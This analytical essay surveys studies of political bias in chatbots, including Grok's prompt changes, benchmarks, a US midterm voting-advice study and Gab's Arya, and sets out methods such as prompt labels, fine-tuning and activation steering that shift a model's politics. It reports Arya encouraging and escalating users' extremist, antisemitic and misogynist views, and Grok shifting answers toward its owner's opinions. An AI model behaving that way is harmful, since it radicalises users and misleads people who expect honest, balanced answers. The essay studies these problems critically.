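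Training may also limit how much a prompt can change a model's politics. thezvi quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, as saying that a prompt can't easily change a model's "overall worldview" or its taboos, and that trying to do so produces a bundle of contradictions. Roon thinks a developer would need thousands of careful example answers instead. If assistants are trained especially heavily on subjects like discrimination, a prompt should have the least influence there. It might even backfire, for example if the phrase "politically incorrect" made a model more alert to offensive content and therefore more cautious.

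Some of the movement may be noise. Röttger and colleagues found that trivial rewording can reverse a model's answer, and a new system prompt changes far more words than they did. The Times could have measured this effect with a control prompt that added an instruction of similar length about formatting, with no political content, and counted how many answers still moved. If a third of them moved left under that prompt too, the leftward movement on social issues would need no political explanation.

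### Whether xAI was removing bias or adding it

xAI's defence is that Grok started out on the left, so moving it right made it more neutral. The premise has good support. Musk wrote in July 2025 that the internet holds far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense because "the right doesn't write very much". Ceron and colleagues' document counts agree with him about the direction. The published prompts also sound fairly neutral, since they ask for varied sources and well-substantiated claims.

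xAI has kept making this argument. It later promoted a newer Grok as the only "non-woke" chatbot on the strength of its answers to a few key questions, as Andrew Mark Miller of Fox News reported. A rival developer told Miller that fewer than 0.01% of its own responses showed any detectable political bias. Neither claim is much help. A company can choose questions that flatter its product, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics, so a tiny share of all responses could still be a large share of the political ones.

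Critics reply that Musk's corrections followed his own opinions more than any general standard. In June 2025 Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support, according to The Decoder. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the July prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more incidents. This does not strictly contradict the earlier answer, because one side can be associated with more incidents and the other with more deaths. But it replaced a supported statement that Musk disliked with a different statistic that favoured his side. The example supports Lee's argument that xAI can't have both truthfulness and answers that suit its owner.

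In the Times's results, according to heise online, Grok's economic answers moved further right and its social answers further left, widening the gap between topics. This also fits poorly with the idea of removing bias, which would bring the answers on each topic closer to the centre. Grok's average could have moved towards the centre while many individual answers became more partisan.

The clearest example concerns a question with no factual answer. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix this by morning, and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his long-standing concerns, as WUSF (2025) reported. Nobody can retrain a large model from scratch overnight, so xAI most likely changed the prompt. The first answer could be called biased, but a neutral correction would have had Grok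 list several threats that people worry about and explain who worries about each. xAI instead replaced one contestable opinion with another that Musk held.

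## Grok in the tests of 2026, and the part played by web search

The first systematic tests of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still put it left of centre. In *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models, gave four models 2,500 political statements. Each model had to agree or disagree in one sentence without hedging, and an AI judge placed the answer on a scale from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.745, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.718, Grok 4 0.655 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 0.646.

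Grok stood out more for how strongly it took sides. About 68% of its answers were at one end of the scale or the other, compared with 39% of Claude's. Only 2% of Grok's answers were near the centre. It strongly agreed both that corporate tax rates should be lower and that companies should share their profits with workers.

Promptfoo also concluded from Grok's lower average on Musk's companies, 0.514, that it was unusually critical of them. But the scale measures political leaning from left to right, so the lower figure means only that Grok's answers about those companies were less left-wing than its other answers.

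Other evidence from 2025 is consistent with this, including the American ratings that Hall described in *AI's Political Architecture*. That November, the conservative outlet PJ Media (2025) published a screenshot in which Grok, given a sample ballot for Virginia, recommended voting for every Democrat. A few screenshots are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that xAI had made Grok conservative by then.

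xAI became SpaceXAI in 2026, though researchers often still use the old name. Several tests from that year put Grok further right than its rivals, and one of them suggests that web search is the reason.

### Role-play scenarios

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested Grok 4.1 and seven other models with 20 role-play scenarios. Each scenario has four stages that put the model under growing pressure to take a side. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue, the character receives a warning for a minor infraction, and the police wrongly flag and interrogate the character. At each stage the model writes out its reasoning and how it will respond.

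Three AI judges rated every response from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five of which Khetan and Khetan associate with the left and five with the right. The overall score is:

score = Σ weight × (rating − 10)

The weights are positive for left-wing traits such as egalitarianism and negative for right-wing ones such as respect for tradition, so the score runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The other seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much across scenarios that this average is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27). The paper also gives Grok's score as −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere, and does not reconcile the three figures.

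Zero isn't necessarily neutral on this scale. When Khetan and Khetan showed the judges a deliberately balanced response, the judges scored it +15.5 on average. Relative to that score, Grok was about 23 points to the right, and the other models were 9 to 23 points to the left. One response is weak evidence for moving the centre, but Grok is well to the right of the other models whichever centre is used.

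Part of this gap comes from Grok's manner. PoliticsBench counts moral certainty as a right-wing trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing one, so a blunt socialist would score further right on both. Grok was the most certain and least nuanced of the eight models. Without these two traits, its score in the trait-by-trait results rises from −17.8 to about −10 and the average of the others falls from 22 to 20, which leaves three quarters of the gap.

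The remaining traits look more libertarian than conservative. Grok received the highest rating for individual responsibility and a below-average rating for deference to authority. In the camera scenario, its character demanded that the police delete its file and audit their records.

### Swedish essays and opinion pieces

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, used a more ordinary task. Before Sweden's September election, the team had six models write policy briefs, speeches, social media captions and other texts in Swedish. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voting advice questionnaires, with 77 writing tasks. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This made 24,717 prompts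 per model and about 148,000 in all.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text, from one that gave only arguments for the proposal (+2) to one that gave only arguments against it (−2). A model's position on a proposal is its average over the neutral prompts, without refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts scored +2, one scored +1, 25 scored 0, 17 scored −1 and 20 scored −2:

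(22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83 on that proposal. Grok's positions also had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models (0.63, against 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest). Migration, crime and gender accounted for the most striking differences:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
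| Sweden should repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Sweden should introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Courts should be able to send children to prison | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Sweden should deport foreigners immediately, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Sweden should ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

These scores should be read with care, because the "neutral" prompts were not very neutral. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. Such wording probably explains why the other five models on average supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing gender law. Grok seems especially likely to argue the side a prompt suggests. On 50 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts gave only supporting arguments, while the same was true of GPT on two.

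A model that supports whatever the prompt proposes will look conservative if the proposals are conservative, as five of the six in the table are. The two gender proposals help to distinguish this tendency from a political leaning, since one is conservative and the other progressive. Grok was 1.13 points above the other models on the conservative proposal and 1.29 points below them on the progressive one, so on gender the difference is political. On migration and crime, all the differences that Bruinsma and colleagues describe in detail involve proposals for tougher policies, so Grok's general tendency to agree could account for some of them.

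Comparing the models with Sweden's parties supports a small but real difference between Grok and the others. Across 97 proposals, including left-wing ones such as a wealth tax, Grok was closer than any other model to the nationalist Sweden Democrats and further than any other from the Left Party. Its average distance from the centre-left Social Democrats was almost identical to that from the centre-right Moderates. The other models were also numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. The study codes each party at 1 or 2 points from neutral on every proposal, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would still be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the measured distances were between 1.45 and 1.92.

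An AI model did all the classification, and the researchers have not yet finished checking a sample by hand. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Musk wants Grok to be more in line with his own views and that "we can also see more of those values" in its texts. The study can't show that Musk caused this, because it didn't compare versions of Grok with different training or prompts.

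### Different verdicts on the same Grok

Other tests of Grok 4.3 produced different results. In the Washington Post's test, Grok's one-sided answers were split almost evenly between left and right, but Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* still grouped it with the left-leaning models. The evaluation company Vetto ranked Grok the most neutral of five models. Grok passed 72% of Vetto's tests at the first attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 30%, although Gemini was the model that most often gave both sides in the Post's test.

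These tests measure different behaviour. Vetto held conversations of 26 to 30 messages, in which a simulated user tried to draw the model towards a political position. A model that resists this pressure may do well even if its short answers, like those the newspaper collected, are one-sided. The Swedish study compared models issue by issue, which can reveal differences that cancel out in an average.

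Grok's average depends especially heavily on which topics are tested, because Grok takes strong positions on both the left and the right. The topics on which it leans right have also changed. The New York Times found that the prompt changes of July 2025 moved many of Grok's answers on social issues to the left, but in the Swedish texts of 2026 its positions on gender were among its most conservative.

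Grok seems to have moved right relative to its rivals since 2025. But Promptfoo, PoliticsBench and the Swedish study used different questions and mostly different rivals, so the size of the change is unknown. Giving Promptfoo's 2,500 statements to the newest Grok would be an easy way to estimate it.

### Choosing candidates in the 2026 midterms

Grok differed most from a rival in a study published shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governorships. The prompt named the race, asked for one candidate, and included the instruction "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

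The researchers used the two companies' APIs with web search on and asked about each race three times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Do AIs have party leanings too?"; 林, 2026) gives the counts used for the first two columns below, taken from Convovo's public data. The last two come from a smaller follow-up.

| Answer | GPT, with search | Grok, with search | GPT, no search | Grok, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
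| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 | 24 | 3 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 | 1 | 0 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined | 313 | 375 | 5 | 27 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 | 30 | 30 |

With search, GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its own. As shares of all answers, these figures fall to 75% and 66%.

GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so neither model was simply naming the likely winner. Grok was more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican was involved in a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

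A forced choice also exaggerates weak preferences. A model that only slightly prefers one party's candidate in every race can name that party's candidate every time. The figures therefore show that each model leans consistently in one direction, but not how strongly. They would not predict how one-sided the models' descriptions of the candidates are.

### What the models searched for

Before choosing, GPT tended to search for the candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT looked up Democratic candidates more often and sometimes did not look up their opponents. Grok was more likely to look up both.

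Grok and GPT also used different sources. Grok's results often included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, which collects information on elections. But a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, so some of GPT's sources may reflect business agreements rather than a political preference.

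Grok doesn't favour conservative sources for every question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, retrieved and cited on that year's Senate races. Grok favoured the New York Times. Asking a model to choose a candidate may lead it to partisan voter guides, which exist to answer that question, while asking for information leads it to newspapers.

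### Whether Grok's lean comes from its searches

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search switched off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT still nearly always chose the Democrat, while Grok mostly declined to choose. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights" and that for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines the answer.

The evidence supports this conclusion well for GPT. With no web pages to influence it, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, a split far too lopsided to be chance, even with only 30 races. The test does not show which stage of training produced the preference.

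The same test shows much less about Grok, which chose a candidate only three times. A model that declines to choose may still have a preference, so the follow-up could not measure whether Grok's Republican lean had disappeared. All three choices were Democrats, but a model choosing at random between the two parties would pick three Democrats one time in eight, and the races in which Grok answered may have been unusual.

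林 reports that Convovo later ran all 479 races without search, again giving the candidates' names. Grok declined all three times in 441 of them, compared with 43 for GPT. Its refusals were therefore not limited to the original 30 races, but its preference is still unknown. This version also changed both search and the information in the prompt. Giving Grok the names with search on would show whether the names affected its willingness to answer.

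A more basic difficulty in separating the effects of search from those of training is that the model writes the queries and decides which results to use. If xAI trained Grok on examples that treated crime and immigration as the most important issues, Grok might search for those issues first and then find pages that favour Republicans. The lean would appear only when search was on, even though it began in training.

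Parikh seems to allow for this, since he suspects that both models were looking for reasons to justify leanings they already had. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok chooses Republicans and OpenAI chooses Democrats"; Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the TechCrunch report, reports that he also attributes to the model an implicit set of values about what matters. If Grok's searches reflect such values, the search results can't fully explain its choices.

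The lean may also have come from text that the researchers could not see. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or perhaps 900 English words, which Parikh called potentially "hidden instructions". They may contain nothing political, since a developer has to tell a model how to use its search tool, and that can take hundreds of words. But in its public prompts of July 2025, xAI told Grok to distrust the media, and a similar instruction here could have led it to partisan sites and X.

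A simple first check would be to compare the number of extra tokens with search on and off. If most of them disappeared with search off, they would probably be instructions for using the search tool.

PoliticsBench and the Swedish study also make it less likely that Grok leans right only because of the web pages it finds. Neither paper mentions giving the models web search, yet Grok was to the right of its rivals in both. Both tested older versions, though, and reached Grok through an API, so unseen instructions could have affected their results too.

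Swapping the models' sources would separate the explanations better. Researchers could save the pages that Grok and GPT each found for each race and give them to the other model. If Grok began choosing Democrats after reading GPT's pages, the sources would explain much of its original answer. If both models kept their preferences, the cause would have to be in the weights or the prompt. The researchers would need to switch off further searching, and Grok would have to pick a candidate in enough of its answers.

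### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default and declines to tell users whom to vote for. Convovo had itself reported that both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question. SpaceXAI did not respond to TechCrunch in time.

A field test supports OpenAI on the narrow question of outright voting recommendations. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans in five states ask ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts in the last days before the election. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

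That is not the same as having no political bias. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources. OpenAI's reply also doesn't explain why GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats so consistently. People using other companies' products built on the API may not get the safeguards of the ChatGPT app.

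### Party recommendations in Japan

A larger experiment on search took place during Japan's election of February 2026. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of 11 parties to invented voters. The models all had web search and included two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched X.

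Each voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home. Most also stated a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues, while a control group stated none. This gives 2 × 2 × 25 = 100 profiles in each of 11 regions, or 1,100 a day for each model. The researchers sent 36,300 requests over the last week of the campaign.

Voters' opinions affected the models' recommendations far more than their personal characteristics did. Models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to voters who opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution than to voters with no stated opinion. Gender, the most influential personal characteristic, changed recommendations by at most 7 points.

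All the models favoured the Communists for left-wing voters, although two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party, held equally left-wing positions on the constitution and nuclear power. This preference for one left-wing party is odd, though recommending a left-wing party to a left-wing voter is not a bias in itself. Grok favoured the Communists as readily as the other models did, recommending them to almost every voter who opposed the amendment, which is hard to explain by Musk's politics. When voters stated no opinion, the web-only Grok recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party about half the time and the Communists less than 2% of the time.

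Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to the sources that models can read. The Communist Party keeps its website and its newspaper, Akahata, fully open, while major Japanese news organisations block AI companies' web crawlers. The party's site was among the three most-cited sites for GPT-5 Mini and for both versions of Grok. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to label 30 web pages as news or public relations. The models reliably labelled ordinary newspapers as news, but they often gave Akahata the same label. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that this is not entirely a mistake, because Akahata publishes news articles and signed editorials in the format of a commercial newspaper.

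This is a plausible mechanism, but the citations don't show that the party's pages caused the recommendations. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. The web-only Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, yet it moved further towards the Communists than GPT-5 Mini did on most of the left-leaning opinions. Grok's heavy use of newspapers also means that the blocking was far from complete. Open websites are also easier to collect for pretraining, so the models could have learned to connect these opinions with the Communist Party before they did any searching.

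The comparison between the two versions of Grok is better evidence of what search does, because they use the same underlying model. Adding access to X lowered the Liberal Democrats' share of recommendations by 1.4 points and the Communists' by 1.0, while Reiwa, on the radical left, gained 1.9. Overall, the recommendations moved slightly to the left, although many Americans associate X with the right. Miyazaki and Hall suggest this is because Japanese candidates of all parties use X. The same source can therefore push a model in different directions in different countries, without any change to the model or the developer's aims. Running Grok 4.7 on the midterm races without access to X would show how much of its lean toward Republicans depends on X.

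## Chatbots built or retrained to be conservative

xAI says it wants Grok to be neutral, so it's hard to say how far right Grok would have to move for xAI to have succeeded. Gab, the right-wing social network behind the chatbot Arya, has a clearer target, because it openly wants a conservative model. Its results, and experiments in which researchers deliberately changed models' politics, suggest that a developer can fairly easily make a model score as right-wing on a quiz. There is much less evidence that the change reaches every topic, or that it leaves the model's accuracy and safety intact.

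### What Gab wants from Arya

Before Gab had a chatbot, its founder, Andrew Torba, wrote of people using AI to build and learn "for the glory of God", according to the Daily Dot. Gab's users were eager for an alternative to ChatGPT, which had written an admiring poem about Joe Biden after declining to write one about Donald Trump.

Gab launched its AI service in early 2024 with more than 100 personas, including one of Adolf Hitler, according to *Gab AI*, an article by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Torba emailed Gab's users to say that Arya was the only model that consistently tested in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass. He also praised the brief appearance of an "uncensored" Grok and said that being uncensored was "a foundational feature" of Arya. Gab therefore wants Arya to be both right-wing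 and unrestricted, which makes it harder to tell what causes its faults.

Outsiders know little about how Gab pursues these aims. WIRED reported in early 2024 that it was unclear which language model Gab's chatbots used, according to the text reproduced on downes.ca. Arya's output at the time included instructions, so Gab was probably steering it at least partly through a system prompt, although chatbots sometimes invent instructions when users ask for them. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate says that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network, but also that no information about the training is public, so the first claim may be a guess. Pretraining is expensive and Gab is small, so it may well have adapted another developer's model, in which case Arya would have started with that model's political lean.

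### The Brookings tests

Gab has at least partly succeeded in making its chatbot, Arya, conservative, judging by *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Researchers there gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Five were mainstream (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok), and two came from conservative social networks (Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search).

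One quiz was the Political Compass. The other, from the Pew Research Center, has 16 questions and sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question in a new chat and told the chatbot to give a sense of its "preferences". If it declined, they told it again to choose an option, repeating this up to five times. They collected three answers to each question and used the most common one.

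Pew's quiz classed Arya as a "Faith and Flag Conservative." On the Compass, it was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both the economic and social scales. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. Nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or didn't answer.

Arya's three answers also differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". Some of these differences may be minor, such as "agree" in place of "strongly agree". But Brookings acknowledges that taking the most common of the three answers hides this inconsistency. Arya's conservatism may therefore be less stable than it appears from its scores.

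Truth Search scored on the left on both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources, which all came from a handful of conservative outlets. Many of the sources had little to do with the question. Its answer about public funding for broadcasters, for example, cited only one article on public broadcasting, alongside others on subjects such as the Chinese Communist Party. Limiting a chatbot to conservative outlets evidently doesn't make it conservative if the articles are irrelevant. Relevant articles might influence it more, as partisan voter guides may have influenced Grok's choice of candidates.

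Despite the change of government in Washington, Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right since Rozado's 2024 tests. It shifted on the Compass, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than its predecessor, so the quizzes provide little evidence of whether those two had moved.

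### Why Arya can lean both ways

When the Washington Post tested Arya less than a year after Brookings did, nearly all of the chatbot's one-sided answers leaned left. Gab may have changed the model in between, but differences between the tests could also explain much of the contrast in results.

Brookings asked Arya for its own preferences, while the newspaper asked about policies. An instruction such as "you are a conservative" describes the model's opinions, so it should affect answers most when a user asks for those opinions. Willison noticed a similar effect in Grok, which looked up Musk's views when asked whom it supported, but not when asked whom one should support.

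The newspaper's 30-word limit could have strengthened this effect, because a model with room for only one argument will tend to give the one its training made most likely. If Gab built Arya on a model trained on ordinary web text, that may often be the left-leaning argument, and the conservative one would appear only in a longer answer. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs, and the same could be true of Arya.

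The newspaper also queried the models through their APIs. If Gab adds its conservative instructions only in its own app, the version the newspaper tested may have run without them, like the "Unprompted Grok" that resembled its rivals in the New York Times test.

A few of Arya's left-coded answers may be compatible with Gab's aims. For example, Arya gave no argument for conquering new territory, but many American conservatives also oppose foreign wars. Such questions can't explain most of the result, because on half of the 30 questions Arya gave only left-leaning arguments. Asking the same version of Arya both sets of questions, in the app and through the API, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

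### How easily a model's politics can move

Brookings concludes that Gab successfully fine-tuned Arya, that is, trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. That may be right, but Arya's quiz answers alone can't confirm it, because a prompt can change a model's answers in much the same way.

The best evidence for this comes from *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli et al., 2025). Seven open models answered the Political Compass test while playing each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most of the answers fell in the left-libertarian quarter. The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and repeated the test. The table shows the average change for four of the models, on scales from −10 to +10. Positive numbers mean a move to the right on the economic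 scale and towards authoritarianism on the social scale.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label, economic | Right-authoritarian label, social | Left-libertarian label, economic | Left-libertarian label, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

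The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction, and the two large models in the table moved by about a quarter to a third of the scale. In most comparisons it had a bigger effect than the left-libertarian label, perhaps partly because the models started out left-libertarian and had less room to move further that way. A developer that wants right-wing quiz scores may therefore need only a few words in the system prompt. But the models were playing a part described in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how they would answer an ordinary question without the label.

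Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects can persist without a special prompt. Rozado demonstrated this in 2023 with RightWingGPT, which praised free-market capitalism and played down the consequences of climate change, according to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*. Rozado never released the model to the public.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rozado's 2024 study showed a limited amount of politically aligned training data is enough to steer a model. It adds that PoliTune, a 2024 project by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, confirmed this with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which needs much less computing power because it trains only a small number of weights. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop even a small company from changing a model's politics this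 way.

Gurgurov and colleagues themselves changed a model's politics without retraining it. They worked with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and studied its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's activity whether the model was reading a liberal or a conservative text. The best classifier was right 90% of the time. They then chose the 256 heads with the most accurate classifiers, a quarter of the total, and added a small push to each one's output while the model answered the Political Compass:

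push = α × σ × v

Here v is the direction from the head's average activity on one side's texts to its average on the other's, scaled to length 1. The term σ is how much the head's activity normally varies along that direction, so heads that vary more get a larger push. The researchers set the overall strength, α.

In English, the push moved the model's position as intended under all 11 phrasings of the prompt. The researchers calculated the directions from English texts alone, but the same directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The model may therefore represent liberal and conservative positions in partly the same way across languages. If so, a developer could change a model's politics in several languages without preparing political material in each.

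However, steering also produced many unusable answers in some languages. With α at 25, steering Turkish answers towards the liberal side raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 on a 62-statement quiz. Steering Romanian answers towards the conservative side raised the average from 2.9 to 25.6. Slovenian answers were almost unaffected. The evidence that a political shift carries over to other languages is therefore weaker for Turkish and Romanian than for Slovenian.

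These studies leave little doubt that a developer can shift a small model's political leaning. They don't establish that the same methods work as well on the much larger models behind the leading chatbots, although labels in the prompt shifted the 70-billion-parameter models at least as readily as the small ones.

### Whether the shift is even across topics

A model's answers can move to the right on average while its answers on some topics stay the same or move left, as many of Grok's answers on social issues did under the prompts of July 2025.

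Bernardelle and colleagues found that the left-libertarian label moved economic answers to the right in three of the four small models. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right on economics under this label than under the right-authoritarian one. The small models may have responded more to "libertarian", which usually implies support for free markets in American English, than to "left". All the large models moved in the intended direction on both scales, so more capable models may follow political instructions more precisely.

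Even the large models didn't move equally on both scales. With the right-authoritarian label, Llama 3.1 70B moved 7.2 points on the social scale and 4.7 on the economic one. The scales have different numbers of questions, so their points aren't strictly comparable. An average for each scale can also hide differences between topics such as abortion and religion.

The evidence therefore suggests that a prompt does not shift a model's views evenly across topics. Whether fine-tuning does is still an open question. Researchers could train a model on conservative answers about half of the topics on a list, then test it on the other half. If its answers on the untrained topics still leaned left, a developer would need examples for every subject users might raise, which would take much more work than raising a quiz score. Arya's mixed results are what one would expect from a model with conservative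 training or instructions on some topics and an inherited lean on the rest.

### The cost in accuracy and safety

Slashdot reports that RightWingGPT sometimes gave false or misleading answers and repeated misinformation when asked about right-wing conspiracy theories. This does not prove that a conservative model has to be less accurate. A model can argue against a carbon tax without denying climate change if its training examples make that distinction. To measure how political training affects accuracy, researchers would have to ask the model the same factual questions before and after the training. They should also train a left-wing version on the same amount of text, because any loss of accuracy might come from fine-tuning in general.

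The clearest evidence of a safety problem concerns Arya. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. The conversations, of up to ten prompts each, covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The simulated user was curious about extremist ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. Two analysts rated the risk of every reply from 1 to 5 and discussed their disagreements.

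They judged 162 of Arya's 180 replies (90%) to be high-risk, compared with about 3% of replies from the nine mainstream chatbots. In three quarters of its replies, Arya encouraged the user's views or pushed them further, often by adding conspiracy claims that the user hadn't raised. It rarely discouraged the user, and only in response to prompts about violence.

These results show that Arya is unsafe, but not that its conservatism is the reason. Gab also wanted an uncensored model, and Arya was the only openly conservative chatbot in the study, so the study can't separate the effects of its politics from those of its missing safeguards. The topics also matter, because hatred of Jews or women is not part of ordinary conservatism. A developer could train a model to favour low taxes and strict border controls while keeping the usual safeguards.

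Dukić and colleagues found that Grok 4 challenged the user and offered detailed guidance in 75.6% of its replies, about as often as Claude (75%). Whatever changes xAI had made to Grok's politics by then, the model was less permissive than Arya. But Grok 4 scored left of centre on other tests, so this result can't show that a firmly conservative model would be equally safe.

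## Companies that train for political balance

OpenAI and Anthropic say they want their chatbots to favour neither the left nor the right, and they count an answer that argues for only one side as a failure. Both companies published tests of their own models in late 2025, and their newest models did well. Outside testers have rated the models less favourably, partly because they were measuring something different.

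### What the two companies ask for

OpenAI's stated aim is that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". ChatGPT is meant to be objective by default, but users can get a one-sided essay if they ask for one. OpenAI counts a one-sided answer as bias if the user didn't request it.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would accept. It also says Claude should try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

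Anthropic pursues these aims in post-training by rewarding answers that come closer to a set of written character traits, some of which date from early 2024. One trait is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is respect for traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views. Anthropic also asks for this behaviour in the Claude app's system prompt, and says that doing so can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Programmers who use Claude through the API don't have to follow these standards.

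The traits and the list can conflict. Under the list, Claude should argue for most viewpoints on request, but one of the traits is not writing rhetoric that could serve as political propaganda. A persuasive essay about abortion could violate that trait even if it follows the list. Anthropic calls the training experimental and says it revises the traits regularly.

OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic's rule depends on whether there is a consensus. Both companies must therefore decide which disputes are settled, as xAI must under its rule for its tutors.

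### OpenAI's test

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic written from different political perspectives. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most conservative one says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't used. The most liberal one asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum.

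GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five types of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of a dispute
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI then gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so it is hard to say how much bias a score of 0.1 represents.

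The scores are more useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another. Those comparisons partly agree with outside evidence, because o3 was also the model that American respondents perceived as left-slanted on 27 of 30 topics.

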